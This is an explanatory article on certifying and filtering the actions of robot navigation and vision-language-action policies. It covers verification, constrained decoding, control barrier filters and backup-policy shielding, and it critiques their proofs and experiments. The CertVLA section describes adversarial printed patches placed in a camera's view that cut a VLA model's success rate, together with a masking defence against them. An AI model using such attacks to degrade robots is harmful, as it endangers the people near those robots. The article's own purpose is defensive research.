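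The competition's problems use sets that are easier to define. Many start from one photograph and let each pixel vary slightly. A proof then covers the same person in the same pose and light, but it doesn't apply if that person takes a step to the left, because the new photograph falls outside the set. In another group of problems the camera moves, but by at most a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one set of problems, the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the rest of the scene. The verifier treats the generator and controller as a single network with these four inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the stated ranges, but it does not cover conditions the generator never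 produces, which might include snow.

An engineer could also define the set as all images in which a person detector responds, but the proof would then not cover the people the detector misses, who are the most at risk.

### Verifying only the last step

Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, avoids both obstacles by verifying only the last and smallest part of the policy. A large model, the controller, turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers called the context vector. A final function keeps each number between −1 and 1. A second network, the safety module, picks the action from the context vector and readings from simple sensors. It has two layers of 32 units and, for the indoor robot in the experiments, about 2,000 parameters, fewer than the collision-avoidance networks have.

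The tiny network above has the same structure, with d as the sensor reading and z as the context vector. The property must hold for every possible context vector, so a full proof would still hold if the controller misread the instruction or hallucinated a doorway, and nobody has to describe a set of images. However, the rules can only refer to what the simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that FEARL cannot express a rule against placing a glass cup near the edge of a table.

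The indoor robot has a LiDAR (a laser range-finder) with 11 rays spread over the 180 degrees in front of it. Each ray measures distances from 0 to 3 metres. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and five rules limit its choice. For example, it must not drive forward if the three middle rays all read below 0.2 metres.

Every rule applies only when two or three neighbouring rays read below 0.2 metres at once. At that distance, the rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so only one can hit a table leg 4 centimetres wide. The robot could therefore drive into the leg without breaking any rule.

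Corsi and colleagues certify the safety module with ε-ProVe, which divides the possible inputs into boxes and runs the network on 3,500 random points in each. If no point breaks a rule, the box joins the certified region. Otherwise, ε-ProVe divides it again, up to a limit. A box with 0.5% of its volume unsafe would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of passing. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe.

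The robot carries out the chosen action without a further check when its current input lies in the certified region. Otherwise, a safety filter checks the action first.

### What the filter changed

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in simulation on a disc moving around a flat arena, the indoor robot, and a four-legged robot in a 16-metre outdoor area. The indoor robot had two versions, one with a custom controller and one with a small VLA model, SmolVLA.

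| | Certified volume | Success, before → after filter | Violations, before → after | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc in an arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The filter removed every violation and usually lowered task success by about two points, but the VLA version lost 12 points. Because an indoor run ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits something or runs out of time, about 17% of the VLA runs must have timed out without the filter and about 32% with it. The filter thus prevented a collision in roughly 3 of every 100 runs but nearly doubled the number of timeouts, possibly because the VLA kept outputting the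 same forbidden move and the filter kept replacing it.

The VLA version also had a larger certified volume than the custom one, yet the filter replaced its actions about nine times as often. Certified volume is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will replace actions, which depends on where the robot spends its time.

Corsi and colleagues then moved a version of the indoor policy to a real Stretch robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres, without retraining it. This version had no overhead view of the room. In 18 runs with the filter, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the filter, it reached its goal equally often, but 27.8% of runs ended in a collision. This is good evidence that the filter helps, although a robot with a true collision rate of about 15% could still complete 18 runs without a collision.

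The certificate for the real robot was weaker than those for the simulated ones. It covered 77.1% of the possible inputs at a stated confidence of 97.6%, but ε-ProVe sampled only 100 points per box. A box with 0.5% of its volume unsafe would pass that check about 61% of the time, so 100 points seem too few to support the stated confidence.

The software also assumes that a ray from the real LiDAR has met no obstacle if it gets no reading, and enters the maximum range of 3 metres. A glass door that returns no echo would look like open space, and the robot could hit it without breaking a rule.

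### Testing the theorem

Corsi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the filtered robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ · D · V.

Here ρ = 0.005 is the share of the certified volume that may be unsafe, and V is the certified share of all possible inputs. D is the peak visiting density, the highest ratio of the time the robot spends around an input to the time it would spend there if it visited all inputs evenly. D is 1 if the robot visits all inputs evenly, and at least 100 if it spends all its time in one hundredth of the input space.

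For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the limit is 0.005 × 0.789 × D, or about 0.0039 D. Once D exceeds about 253, the limit is above 1, and the theorem allows a violation at every step.

D is almost certainly larger than that. Three of the context numbers indicate which of three goals the robot should approach, so their values stay close to one of three fixed combinations. Even if we generously assume that each number varies over a tenth of its range, the robot's inputs occupy at most 3 × (1/10)³ = 0.3% of the volume, so D is at least 333. Including the other 20 inputs can only raise it. A companion theorem bounds how much reward can be lost by using the filter, but for this robot the bound is more than 100 times the maximum reward even if D is 1.

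Volume is a poor measure of danger for another reason. If each ray varies evenly between 0 and 3 metres, at least one of the five rules applies in only about 1% of the volume, because a rule applies only when two or three rays are below 0.2 metres at once. No action can break a rule in the other 99%. The certificate allows errors in 0.5% of the certified region, or about 0.4% of the total volume. Those errors could all lie where a rule applies, so the certificate would still be true if the network chose a forbidden action in about 40% of those situations. This also weakens the protection against a confused controller, since its context vectors might fall where the errors are.

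The proof also assumes that the filter always has a safe action available. If the three leftmost and three rightmost rays all measure less than 0.2 metres, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions.

The evidence for FEARL's safety therefore comes from the tests, which found no violations, rather than from the theorem. A simpler design would also do better here. With three actions and five rules, a program can check every action at every step in almost no time, which would catch any errors in the certified region. Corsi and colleagues argue plausibly that such checks need a lot of computation when actions are continuous and there are many constraints, but their experiments don't test this.

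### Single actions and whole missions

Each of FEARL's properties forbids a particular action in a particular situation. They don't require the robot to achieve anything, so a robot that spins in the middle of an empty room satisfies all five indoor rules. They also can't express a deadline such as "reach the charger within 60 steps".

Sometimes rules about single actions together imply an invariant. For example, the disc must not move towards a wall when it is within 10% of the arena's width from that wall, and each step covers about 1% of the width. If the disc always follows this rule, it can never leave the arena.

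A robot can obey the outdoor rules at every step and still reach a wall. Near a wall, the rules forbid driving forward only if the robot is facing within 45 degrees of directly toward it. A robot facing 50 degrees away from that direction may drive forward, and if it keeps doing so, it will reach the wall without breaking a rule. To prove that a robot stays out of the bedroom, an engineer would need to prove both that the network obeys the rules and that any robot obeying them stays out.

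### Certifying actions against visual attacks

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies a property of complete VLA models without analysing their weights. It addresses attacks in which someone places a printed patch or patterned object in view of the camera to make the model fail. On a real robot arm, one such patch reduced π0.5's success rate from 90% to 40%.

CertVLA blacks out parts of the image and compares the resulting actions. Suppose three masks cover the left, middle and right of the image, and a patch lies somewhere under one of them. With the left masked, the model outputs a movement of 3.0 centimetres. CertVLA keeps that mask and adds each of the three masks in turn, which gives 3.0, 3.2 and 2.9 centimetres. One of these predictions must come from an image in which the patch is fully covered. It is unclear which one, but 3.0 is within 0.2 centimetres of all three, so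 it is within 0.2 centimetres of the one the patch could not affect. The robot can therefore move 3.0 centimetres.

If the patch was in the middle and had changed the first output to −5.0, adding the middle mask would bring the output back to about 3. Because the two outputs would disagree, CertVLA would reject the left mask and try another. If no mask passes, the robot carries out the most consistent action found, but the run loses its certificate.

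Real policies output action chunks, and masking part of an image changes these slightly even without an attack. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for such changes by conformal prediction on patch-free runs, at a level where at least half of these runs should pass at every decision. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but let the executed actions differ more from the patch-free predictions. The comparisons also take a lot of computing. With 64 masks, one of the settings they tested, accepting even the first mask requires querying the VLA model about 65 times per decision.

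By the theorem, every chunk executed in a certified run is within the tolerance of a prediction made with the patch covered. This holds for any patch up to the stated size, even one designed to defeat CertVLA. The table shows average success in simulation under patch attacks, and the share of all runs that both succeeded and received a certificate.

| Model | Success with CertVLA | Successful and certified |
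|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

In a test of only ten trials on the real arm, CertVLA raised π0.5's success rate under attack from 40% to 60%, and 30% of runs were both successful and certified.

The certificate implies task success only if we also assume that every run whose actions stay this close to patch-free predictions completes the task, which is close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because π0.5 failed one real trial in ten even without a patch.

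A specification such as G ¬bedroom (never enter the bedroom) is independent of the policy, whereas CertVLA measures the policy against its own behaviour when it cannot see the patch. CertVLA can therefore certify a drive into the bedroom if the policy would make it without any patch in view. A mask may also cover an obstacle, so the model may output the same unsafe movement whichever second mask is added and pass the test.

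## Correcting unsafe actions one step at a time

A safety filter can enforce a constraint without analysing the policy network. It predicts the state that would follow each proposed action and changes the action if that state breaks the constraint. (FEARL's filter is simpler and only compares actions with a fixed list of rules.) For an invariant such as G ¬bedroom, looking one step ahead is enough if the prediction is accurate and the robot always has at least one safe action.

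### Removing or reweighting moves

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, the three household navigation policies that choose from a short list of moves. All three are transformers that take camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". They differ mainly in training. SPOC imitates shortest routes through simulated houses. PoliFormer combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. FLaRe fine-tunes a pretrained policy with large-scale reinforcement learning.

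At each step, the network gives every move a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Before the softmax, SafeDec simulates each move with a simple dynamics model. A robot at (x, z) with heading θ that drives forward by d ends up at (x + d cos θ, z + d sin θ), and a turn changes only θ. For each move, SafeDec adds the predicted position to the record of the run so far and computes the robustness value ρ of the STL formula.

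The strict variant, hard constrained decoding, sets the logit of every violating move to minus infinity, which is how GraFT removes ungrammatical tokens. The softer variant, robustness constrained decoding, keeps every move but gives safer ones a larger bonus:

new logit = old logit + β · exp(αρ),

where α and β are positive constants. Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres from a forbidden region and facing it. Driving forward 0.2 metres gives ρ = −0.1, and turning on the spot gives ρ = 0.1. If the policy's logit for driving forward is higher by 2, it prefers that move to the turn with a probability of 88%. With α = 1 and β = 10, the bonuses are about 9.05 and 11.05, which cancels the difference, so each move now has a probability of 50%. The strict variant would give driving forward a probability of zero.

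Kapoor and colleagues defend accepting a 50% chance of entering a forbidden region. They argue that the dynamics model is only approximate, so a move that looks slightly unsafe may be fine in reality, and removing it can leave a robot stuck.

The SafeDec experiments covered four kinds of formula: avoid certain regions, stay inside allowed regions, don't enter one region before visiting another, and never return to a region after leaving it. The last two depend on the past, but a one-step check can handle them because SafeDec keeps a record of the run. Each cell in the table shows the satisfaction rate, then task success, averaged over the four formulas with 200 simulated runs per formula. The "default move" column shows results for a conventional safety filter, which replaces any violating move the policy picks with a harmless one, such as turning on the spot.

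| Policy | No constraint | Default move | Strict variant | Softer variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 77.5% / 80.9% | 100% / 70.4% | 100% / 72.6% | 93.9% / 77.1% |
| FLaRe | 74.4% / 81.1% | 100% / 72.3% | 100% / 74.5% | 87.0% / 78.4% |
| PoliFormer | 75.8% / 81.1% | 100% / 69.3% | 100% / 73.3% | 90.5% / 78.3% |

The strict variant's perfect record is expected from the argument about invariants. Turning on the spot doesn't change the robot's position, so a robot that currently satisfies one of these formulas always has a safe move. The strict variant lowers task success by about 7 or 8 points. It still did better than the default move in all twelve combinations of policy and formula, by 0.5 to 5 points, because it lets the policy choose among the remaining moves.

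These figures don't establish Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the softer variant offers the better trade-off, because a run that finds the mug by crossing a forbidden region counts as a task success. If violations are equally common in successful and failed runs, the softer variant completes the task without a violation in about 72%, 68% and 71% of runs for the three policies, slightly less often than the strict variant.

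When random noise of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree was added to each step to test errors in the dynamics model, satisfaction fell only slightly. Adding the strict variant to SafeVLA, the policy trained to avoid unsafe events, cut the safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 on rules about fragile and dangerous objects, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. The filter therefore still prevents many violations after safety training. SafeDec needs the coordinates of every region and an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which the simulator supplied.

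Masking also differs from the ideal Kapoor and colleagues describe, which is to sample from the policy's own distribution over whole runs, restricted to those that satisfy the formula. Suppose the policy moves left or right with 50% probability each. Without masking, 10% of its runs would satisfy the formula after a left move, and 90% after a right move. The ideal method would choose left only 10% of the time. Masking still chooses it 50% of the time, because neither move breaks the formula immediately, and then has to correct the policy much more often.

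### Control barrier functions

A VLA model that outputs continuous motion has no list of moves to mask. Filters for such models mostly use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative where it is unsafe. The safe set is all states with h ≥ 0. To prevent collisions, h can be the distance to the obstacle.

Requiring only that h stay above zero would allow the robot to race towards the obstacle and stop dead at the last moment. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall:

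dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the gain α is a positive constant. Suppose the gripper has 0.20 metres of clearance, the gain is 1 per second and the policy proposes moving straight at the obstacle at 0.5 m/s. The clearance would then fall by 0.5 metres per second, but the condition allows at most 1 × 0.20 = 0.2. The filter therefore cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. At 0.10 metres of clearance, the limit is 0.1 m/s. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the clearance after t seconds is 0.20 · e^(−t), which is about 7 centimetres after one second and 1 centimetre after three, but never zero.

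The safety proof uses the same reasoning. If h starts at or above zero and the condition holds at every moment, h can never fall below h(0) · e^(−αt), so the robot never leaves the safe set.

Usually many actions meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the policy in the example also commands a velocity of 0.3 m/s parallel to the obstacle's surface, the filter leaves that component unchanged. If the whole proposed action already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it at all. A standard solver computes the filter's output in about a millisecond.

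Real controllers hold each command for a short time, so the condition can fail between commands. At 20 commands a second and a gain of 10, a robot moving straight at a wall may use up half its clearance before the next command. Holding the same command for more than 0.1 seconds could take it into the wall.

The filter also needs at least one available action that meets the condition. Suppose someone pushes a box towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s from 0.20 metres away, with the gain back at 1. The gripper has to retreat at at least 0.3 m/s. If its top speed is 0.25 m/s, the problem has no solution, and the filter needs some other rule.

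### VLSA: one obstacle and the gripper

A filter that uses a barrier function needs the obstacle's position, which a VLA model doesn't output. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) obtains it from camera images. Its system, AEGIS, gives a vision-language model the instruction and a picture of the scene, and the model names the single object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the picture, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and represents the gripper by another ellipsoid. The barrier function h is the distance between the two.

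Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated runs based on LIBERO, with an obstacle near the target object or across the arm's path. Adding AEGIS raised the share of runs in which the VLA model π0.5 avoided collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%, and its task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. A knocked-over carton can block the view of the target or push the target out of place, so preventing collisions also helps the robot complete the task.

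AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. The second condition can fail because AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud to remove stray measurements. On a tall bottle, those are the points at the top and the base, so part of the bottle may stick out of the ellipsoid. The proof also doesn't cover other objects on the table, the robot's forearm or whatever the gripper is holding.

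### Moving obstacles, whole arms and held objects

AEGIS measures the obstacle once, at the start of a run. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles moving obstacles by treating every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. They found that one attention head (a small component that weights different parts of the image) in π0.5 reliably picks out that object. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, so their filter, KNOWS, can update the target at every step while a separate tracker follows all the objects.

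With moving obstacles, the arm collided in 27% of runs with KNOWS, compared with 71% with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. With static obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than that filter, with collisions in 27% of runs compared with 21%. If no action meets the barrier condition, KNOWS stops the arm. Its developers call the barrier a practical safety margin and don't claim it certifies that the arm won't collide.

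The forearm can also knock over a glass that the gripper avoids. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own barrier condition. The filter keeps the shape of the obstacle's ellipsoid fixed and updates its centre every five steps using optical flow, which follows patches of pixels between images and takes little compute. In simulation, runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a small real arm, they fell from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, but completed tasks also fell, from 13 to 11.

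Agarwal is unusually clear about the assumptions under which the barrier conditions keep the arm safe: the obstacle is still, the program knows all positions and shapes exactly, and a solution always exists. None of these is certain in the deployed system. When there is no solution, the system carries out the policy's original action, which the filter was about to correct. Stopping, as KNOWS does, seems a better default, although it doesn't help if the obstacle is moving towards the arm.

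Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid having to name or model individual objects. Depth sensors fill in an occupancy map, a 3D grid in which each cell is either free or occupied. A solver then computes h everywhere in the free space from Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,

with f negative and h = 0 on every surface. In one dimension, with f = −2 and walls at 0 and 1, the solution is h = x(1 − x), which is zero at both walls and highest midway between them. The same calculation works for obstacles of any shape, including hollow ones that an ellipsoid would fill in.

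VLPSA enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. To protect the surface between them, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points. When the gripper picks something up, VLPSA adds points around that object as well. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that neither the arm nor the held object will collide if the map includes every part of every obstacle, the object doesn't slip and the motors follow the commanded speeds. The proof also requires the object to start clear of its surroundings. At pick-up, the object is still touching the table, so the filter has to guide it into the safe set first.

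On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS in the same set-up. But AEGIS completed more tasks (68.1% compared with 55.5%), and the two completed tasks without collisions at similar rates (54.4% and 52.1%). Some of VLPSA's failures occurred because π0.5 reached for the wrong object and the filter correctly blocked contact with it. Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated VLPSA on a real arm in clutter with people interfering, but didn't report a success rate.

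### Correcting the action while the model generates it

The filters described so far change an action after the VLA model has finished generating it. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, intervene during generation. π0.5 turns noise into a chunk of ten actions in ten small steps. After each step, their program adds up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict ten gripper positions. It then requires

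h(next position) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current position)

for each successive pair, with γ = 0.9, so each movement may use up at most 90% of the remaining clearance. If the chunk breaks this rule, the program finds the smallest change to its 30 position values that satisfies it. The network receives the corrected chunk at its next step and can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

This method looks further ahead than a one-step filter, but only to the end of the chunk. It avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO runs and completed the task in 81.6%. AEGIS, also limited to movement without rotation, avoided collisions in 77.9% and completed the task in 68.1%. The difference was greatest on long tasks, with success rates of 76.8% and 43.8%. But the new method took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images, so the comparison favours the new method.

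English and colleagues don't prove that the complete system is safe, and their distance formula can overestimate the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle. It measures from the point where a straight line from the gripper's centre to the obstacle's centre leaves the gripper's ellipsoid, which is not always the closest point. For an obstacle centred 10 centimetres away along the ellipsoid's shortest axis and 10 along its longest, the overestimate is about 7 millimetres, while the safety margin is only 10 millimetres.

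The table compares the five filters, all applied to π0.5 in simulation. The percentages show results first without the filter, then with it. KNOWS and Agarwal's filter were tested with moving obstacles and the others with static ones, and the definitions of a collision differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Filter | Source of obstacle geometry | Protected parts | Runs without a collision | Task success | Proof |
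|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Cameras, one object, at the start | Gripper | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | If the ellipsoids enclose both bodies |
| KNOWS | Cameras, all objects except the target, every step | Gripper | 23.8% → 73.1% | 69.4% → 69.1% | None |
| Agarwal | Cameras, one object, every five steps | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | For a still obstacle and exact geometry |
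| VLPSA | Occupancy map | Whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | If the map misses nothing and the grasp holds |
| English and colleagues | Simulator | Gripper | 18.7% → 82.8% | 50.9% → 81.6% | None |

### Why collisions remain

The filter has a safety proof but still allows collisions in nearly a third of runs. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size, and add that the unprotected parts of the arm sometimes hit things.

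Later experiments suggest that perception is only part of the problem. When Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle every time, it still avoided collisions in only 73.0% of runs. Agarwal tested a filter that protected only the gripper on static obstacles, and 31.3% of runs had a collision. Exact knowledge of the obstacle reduced this to 21.9%, and protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced it to 14.4%.

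Held objects probably account for much of the rest. Without the extra points around the held object, VLPSA's collision-avoidance rate fell from 91.2% to 76.7%, though it still protected the whole arm. Collision counts also include some very minor events. Agarwal counts any run in which the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre as a collision. In about half of the collisions that remained with the filter on, the simulator recorded no contact between the robot and the obstacle.

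### Corrections that lead the policy into unfamiliar states

As in the sponge and drawer experiments, a filter can keep the arm safe but cause the task to fail. With AEGIS, task success on SafeLIBERO's long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it rose on the other three groups. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to recover.

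A robot can also get stuck. In the example with 0.20 metres of clearance, the filter slows the gripper but doesn't steer it around the obstacle, so if the policy keeps proposing the same forward motion, the gripper creeps closer. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a route past the obstacle, with points where the arm should enter the detour, leave it and rejoin its original path. The filter still enforces the barrier condition strictly, but among the actions that meet it, the filter favours those that follow the route. The share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%. That is only eight more runs out of 320, which could easily be chance, and the share fell on one of the four groups of tasks.

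InteR-VLA, Huang and colleagues' method of training on detours, changes the demonstrations instead, so that the policy is trained from the kinds of position a filter might push the robot into. They support this with a short mathematical argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_d the distribution in demonstrations with detours, and p_f the distribution the robot encounters with the filter on. If p_d is closer to p_f than p₀ is, then any mixture of the two is also closer to p_f than p₀ is.

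The argument is correct, but it depends on the important assumption that the detours resemble what the filter will do. Nobody can measure p_f before deployment, and retraining the policy changes it. The experiments are more convincing. Besides the large gains in task success with 150 such demonstrations, Huang and colleagues found that 50 were enough to raise π0.5's success on the sponge task from 5% to between 50% and 60%. For the same number of demonstrations, success was higher when they showed more ways around the obstacle.

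The skill also carried over between tasks. A policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations of closing a drawer closed it safely in 5% of runs. Adding demonstrations of carrying a sponge around an obstacle raised this to 65%. Each of these figures comes from only 20 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. The filter is still needed, since policies trained this way hit obstacles without it.

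### Why a one-step check cannot enforce a deadline

These filters can't enforce F[0,60] charger, the requirement to reach the charger within 60 steps, even with better perception or training. If SafeDec's strict variant were given this formula, it would allow every move up to step 59, even if the robot were driving away from the charger, because no single move violates the formula before then. If the robot had still not arrived at step 60, every move would violate the formula and the filter would have none to allow. Kapoor and colleagues therefore restrict SafeDec to formulas that forbid something, excluding those that require something to happen.

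The softer variant would at least steer the robot in roughly the right direction, because the robustness value rises whenever the robot gets closer to the charger than before. But that value is based on straight-line distance, so if the charger is behind a wall, the best-scoring moves may keep the robot pressed against the wall while the doorway is at the other end of the room. To reject a wrong turn at step 30, a program would have to work out whether any sequence of moves from the resulting position could still reach the charger by step 60.

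## Enforcing deadlines and ordered tasks by checking the remaining mission

A robot that can choose from six moves at every step has about 2 × 10²³ possible sequences for its last 30 steps, far too many to check. Yüksel and Aksaray check only one sequence per move. They add a backup policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the constraint, and they allow a move only if the backup policy could still satisfy the constraint after that move.

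The idea comes from safety research. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a robot follows its learned policy as long as a backup policy could bring it from the next state to one where it can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Yüksel and Aksaray extend this test to deadlines and ordered tasks.

### Simulating the rest of the mission

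At each step, the foundation model assigns a probability to every move, and a program tests each move as follows:

1. It uses the dynamics model to predict where the move would take the robot.
2. From there, it simulates the backup policy up to the formula's horizon, the last step that matters to the formula.
3. It joins the simulated states to those the robot has already passed through and computes the robustness value of the whole trajectory.
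4. If the value is positive, it keeps the move. Otherwise it sets the move's probability to zero.

The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and the robot draws its move from them.

Suppose the robot must reach the charger by step 60. At step 30 it is facing the charger and needs 22 forward moves, so it has eight steps to spare. If it reverses by one move, it has 29 steps left and needs 23, which leaves six to spare. A turn of 30 degrees also uses two steps, one to turn away and one to turn back. All of these moves pass the test, so the robot can keep following the foundation model as it looks for the remote. After four backward moves, the robot has 26 steps left and needs all of them. Now only the forward move passes, and the robot has to drive straight to the charger even if the model ranks another action higher.

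The test therefore intervenes late and does not reward early arrival. This leaves the model as much time as possible for its mission, but may leave no spare time if a wheel slips. The test considers all the remaining time, whereas the controller that Torshizi and colleagues use barely reacts to a deadline more than 1.6 seconds away.

Including the past states in the trajectory lets the test enforce ordered tasks. For example, ¬charger U stove forbids docking before the robot has checked the stove, so a move onto the charger fails the test until the trajectory includes a visit to the stove, and passes after that.

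The program simulates the backup policy because simulating the foundation model would require camera images from places the robot has not reached. The backup policy needs only the robot's position, a record of its progress and a floor plan with the walls, the large furniture and the regions named in the formula. The floor plan doesn't have to show where the remote is, because the foundation model is still used to find it.

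### Why rescaling is the smallest change

Many probability distributions avoid the forbidden moves. Yüksel and Aksaray choose the one closest to the foundation model's own, on the grounds that the model is likely to perform worse the further its actions depart from what it learned. They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution p and a new distribution q, it is

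KL(q, p) = Σ q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a)),

summed over the moves a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Let Z be the total probability that the model gave to the moves that passed, and let r be the rescaled distribution, so that r(a) = p(a)/Z for each of those moves. Replacing p(a) with Z · r(a) in the formula gives

KL(q, p) = KL(q, r) − log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the other term on the right reaches its minimum of zero when q equals r. Rescaling is therefore the smallest possible change, and its size is −log Z. Yüksel and Aksaray reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

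If the model gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first one fails the test, Z is 0.4. The new probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split between the two remaining moves would give 1.06 nats. If the passing moves had a combined probability of 0.01, the smallest possible divergence would be about 4.6 nats.

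The general version of the method requires only that the moves that pass the check have a combined probability of at least δ. Yüksel and Aksaray set δ to 1. With δ = 0.9, the robot could have a 10% chance at every step of making a move the backup policy cannot recover from.

This is the smallest change at each step, but not necessarily over the whole run. The model may choose, with high confidence, a direction that requires large corrections later, as it can with SafeDec's masking.

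### Why the run satisfies the formula

Besides the two assumptions given in the first section, exact dynamics and a backup policy that succeeds from the start, the proof needs the backup policy to be deterministic, so that it always makes the same move in the same situation. The argument then goes step by step:

- At the start, the backup policy's own first move passes the test, because continuing with the backup policy satisfies the formula.
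- Suppose the robot makes any move that passes. The simulation has shown that the backup policy succeeds from the resulting state. At the next step, the backup policy's move therefore passes too, so there is always at least one move to choose from.
- At the last step before the horizon, the simulated trajectory of the chosen move is the robot's actual trajectory, and it satisfies the formula.

If the foundation model declares its mission complete before the formula is satisfied, the robot follows the backup policy for the remaining steps. The simulation after the model's last move has already shown that this satisfies the formula.

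An operator can test the assumption about the backup policy by simulating the policy once before the robot sets off. If the policy fails, the operator can refuse the mission, although a better backup policy might have completed it. The assumption about the robot's motion is much harder to meet because it requires the floor plan to be accurate and stay accurate. A closed door or a chair in a corridor can invalidate the proof. Real wheels also never move a robot exactly 0.2 metres.

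The guarantee ends at the horizon, after which the robot follows the foundation model without any test. In one experiment, Yüksel and Aksaray ban the robot from the bedroom for the first 160 steps, but a run can last 500. Extending the ban to the whole run requires a formula that covers all 500 steps, and the program then has to simulate up to 500 steps for every move.

Some requirements have no last step, such as returning to the charger again and again. For these, *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) requires the backup policy to bring the robot from every state in the target region back to that region after a fixed time. If it does, the robot can keep returning indefinitely, so checking the requirement doesn't involve simulating forever.

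### When no move passes

If both assumptions hold, at least one move always passes the test. If the robot's real motion differs from the prediction, every move may fail. When they all fail, the robot makes the backup policy's move and tests again at the next step.

This is a sensible default, but it loses some protection. Suppose the wheels slip when the robot has no steps to spare, and it can no longer reach the charger by step 60. The formula F[0,60] charger ∧ G[0,T] ¬bedroom will now be false whatever the robot does, so harmless moves fail the test just as moves into the bedroom do. The robot stays out of the bedroom only if the backup policy happens to avoid it. An engineer could prevent this by enforcing the ban with a separate one-step filter, which would keep working after the robot had missed its deadline.

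### One instruction under two constraints

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished houses, with SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, the navigation policies that SafeDec also used. They repeated FLaRe's search for an alarm clock, with one clock in the bedroom and one in the bathroom, under two different formulas:

φ₁ = F[0,150] G[0,10] charger ∧ G[0,160] ¬bedroom

φ₂ = (¬charger U[0,150] stove) ∧ F[0,150] G[0,10] charger ∧ G[0,160] ¬bathroom

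Both require the robot to start a ten-step stay at the charger within 150 steps. φ₂ also requires it to check the stove first, which means standing at the kitchen counter and facing the stove.

Under φ₁, the robot went to the charger, stayed there for the required time and then found the clock in the bathroom. Under φ₂, it drove to the kitchen counter, turned to the stove, docked, and found the clock in the bedroom. Both runs used the same model and instruction, so only the formula explains the difference. These single runs illustrate the method but don't show how often it works.

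### The cost in task success

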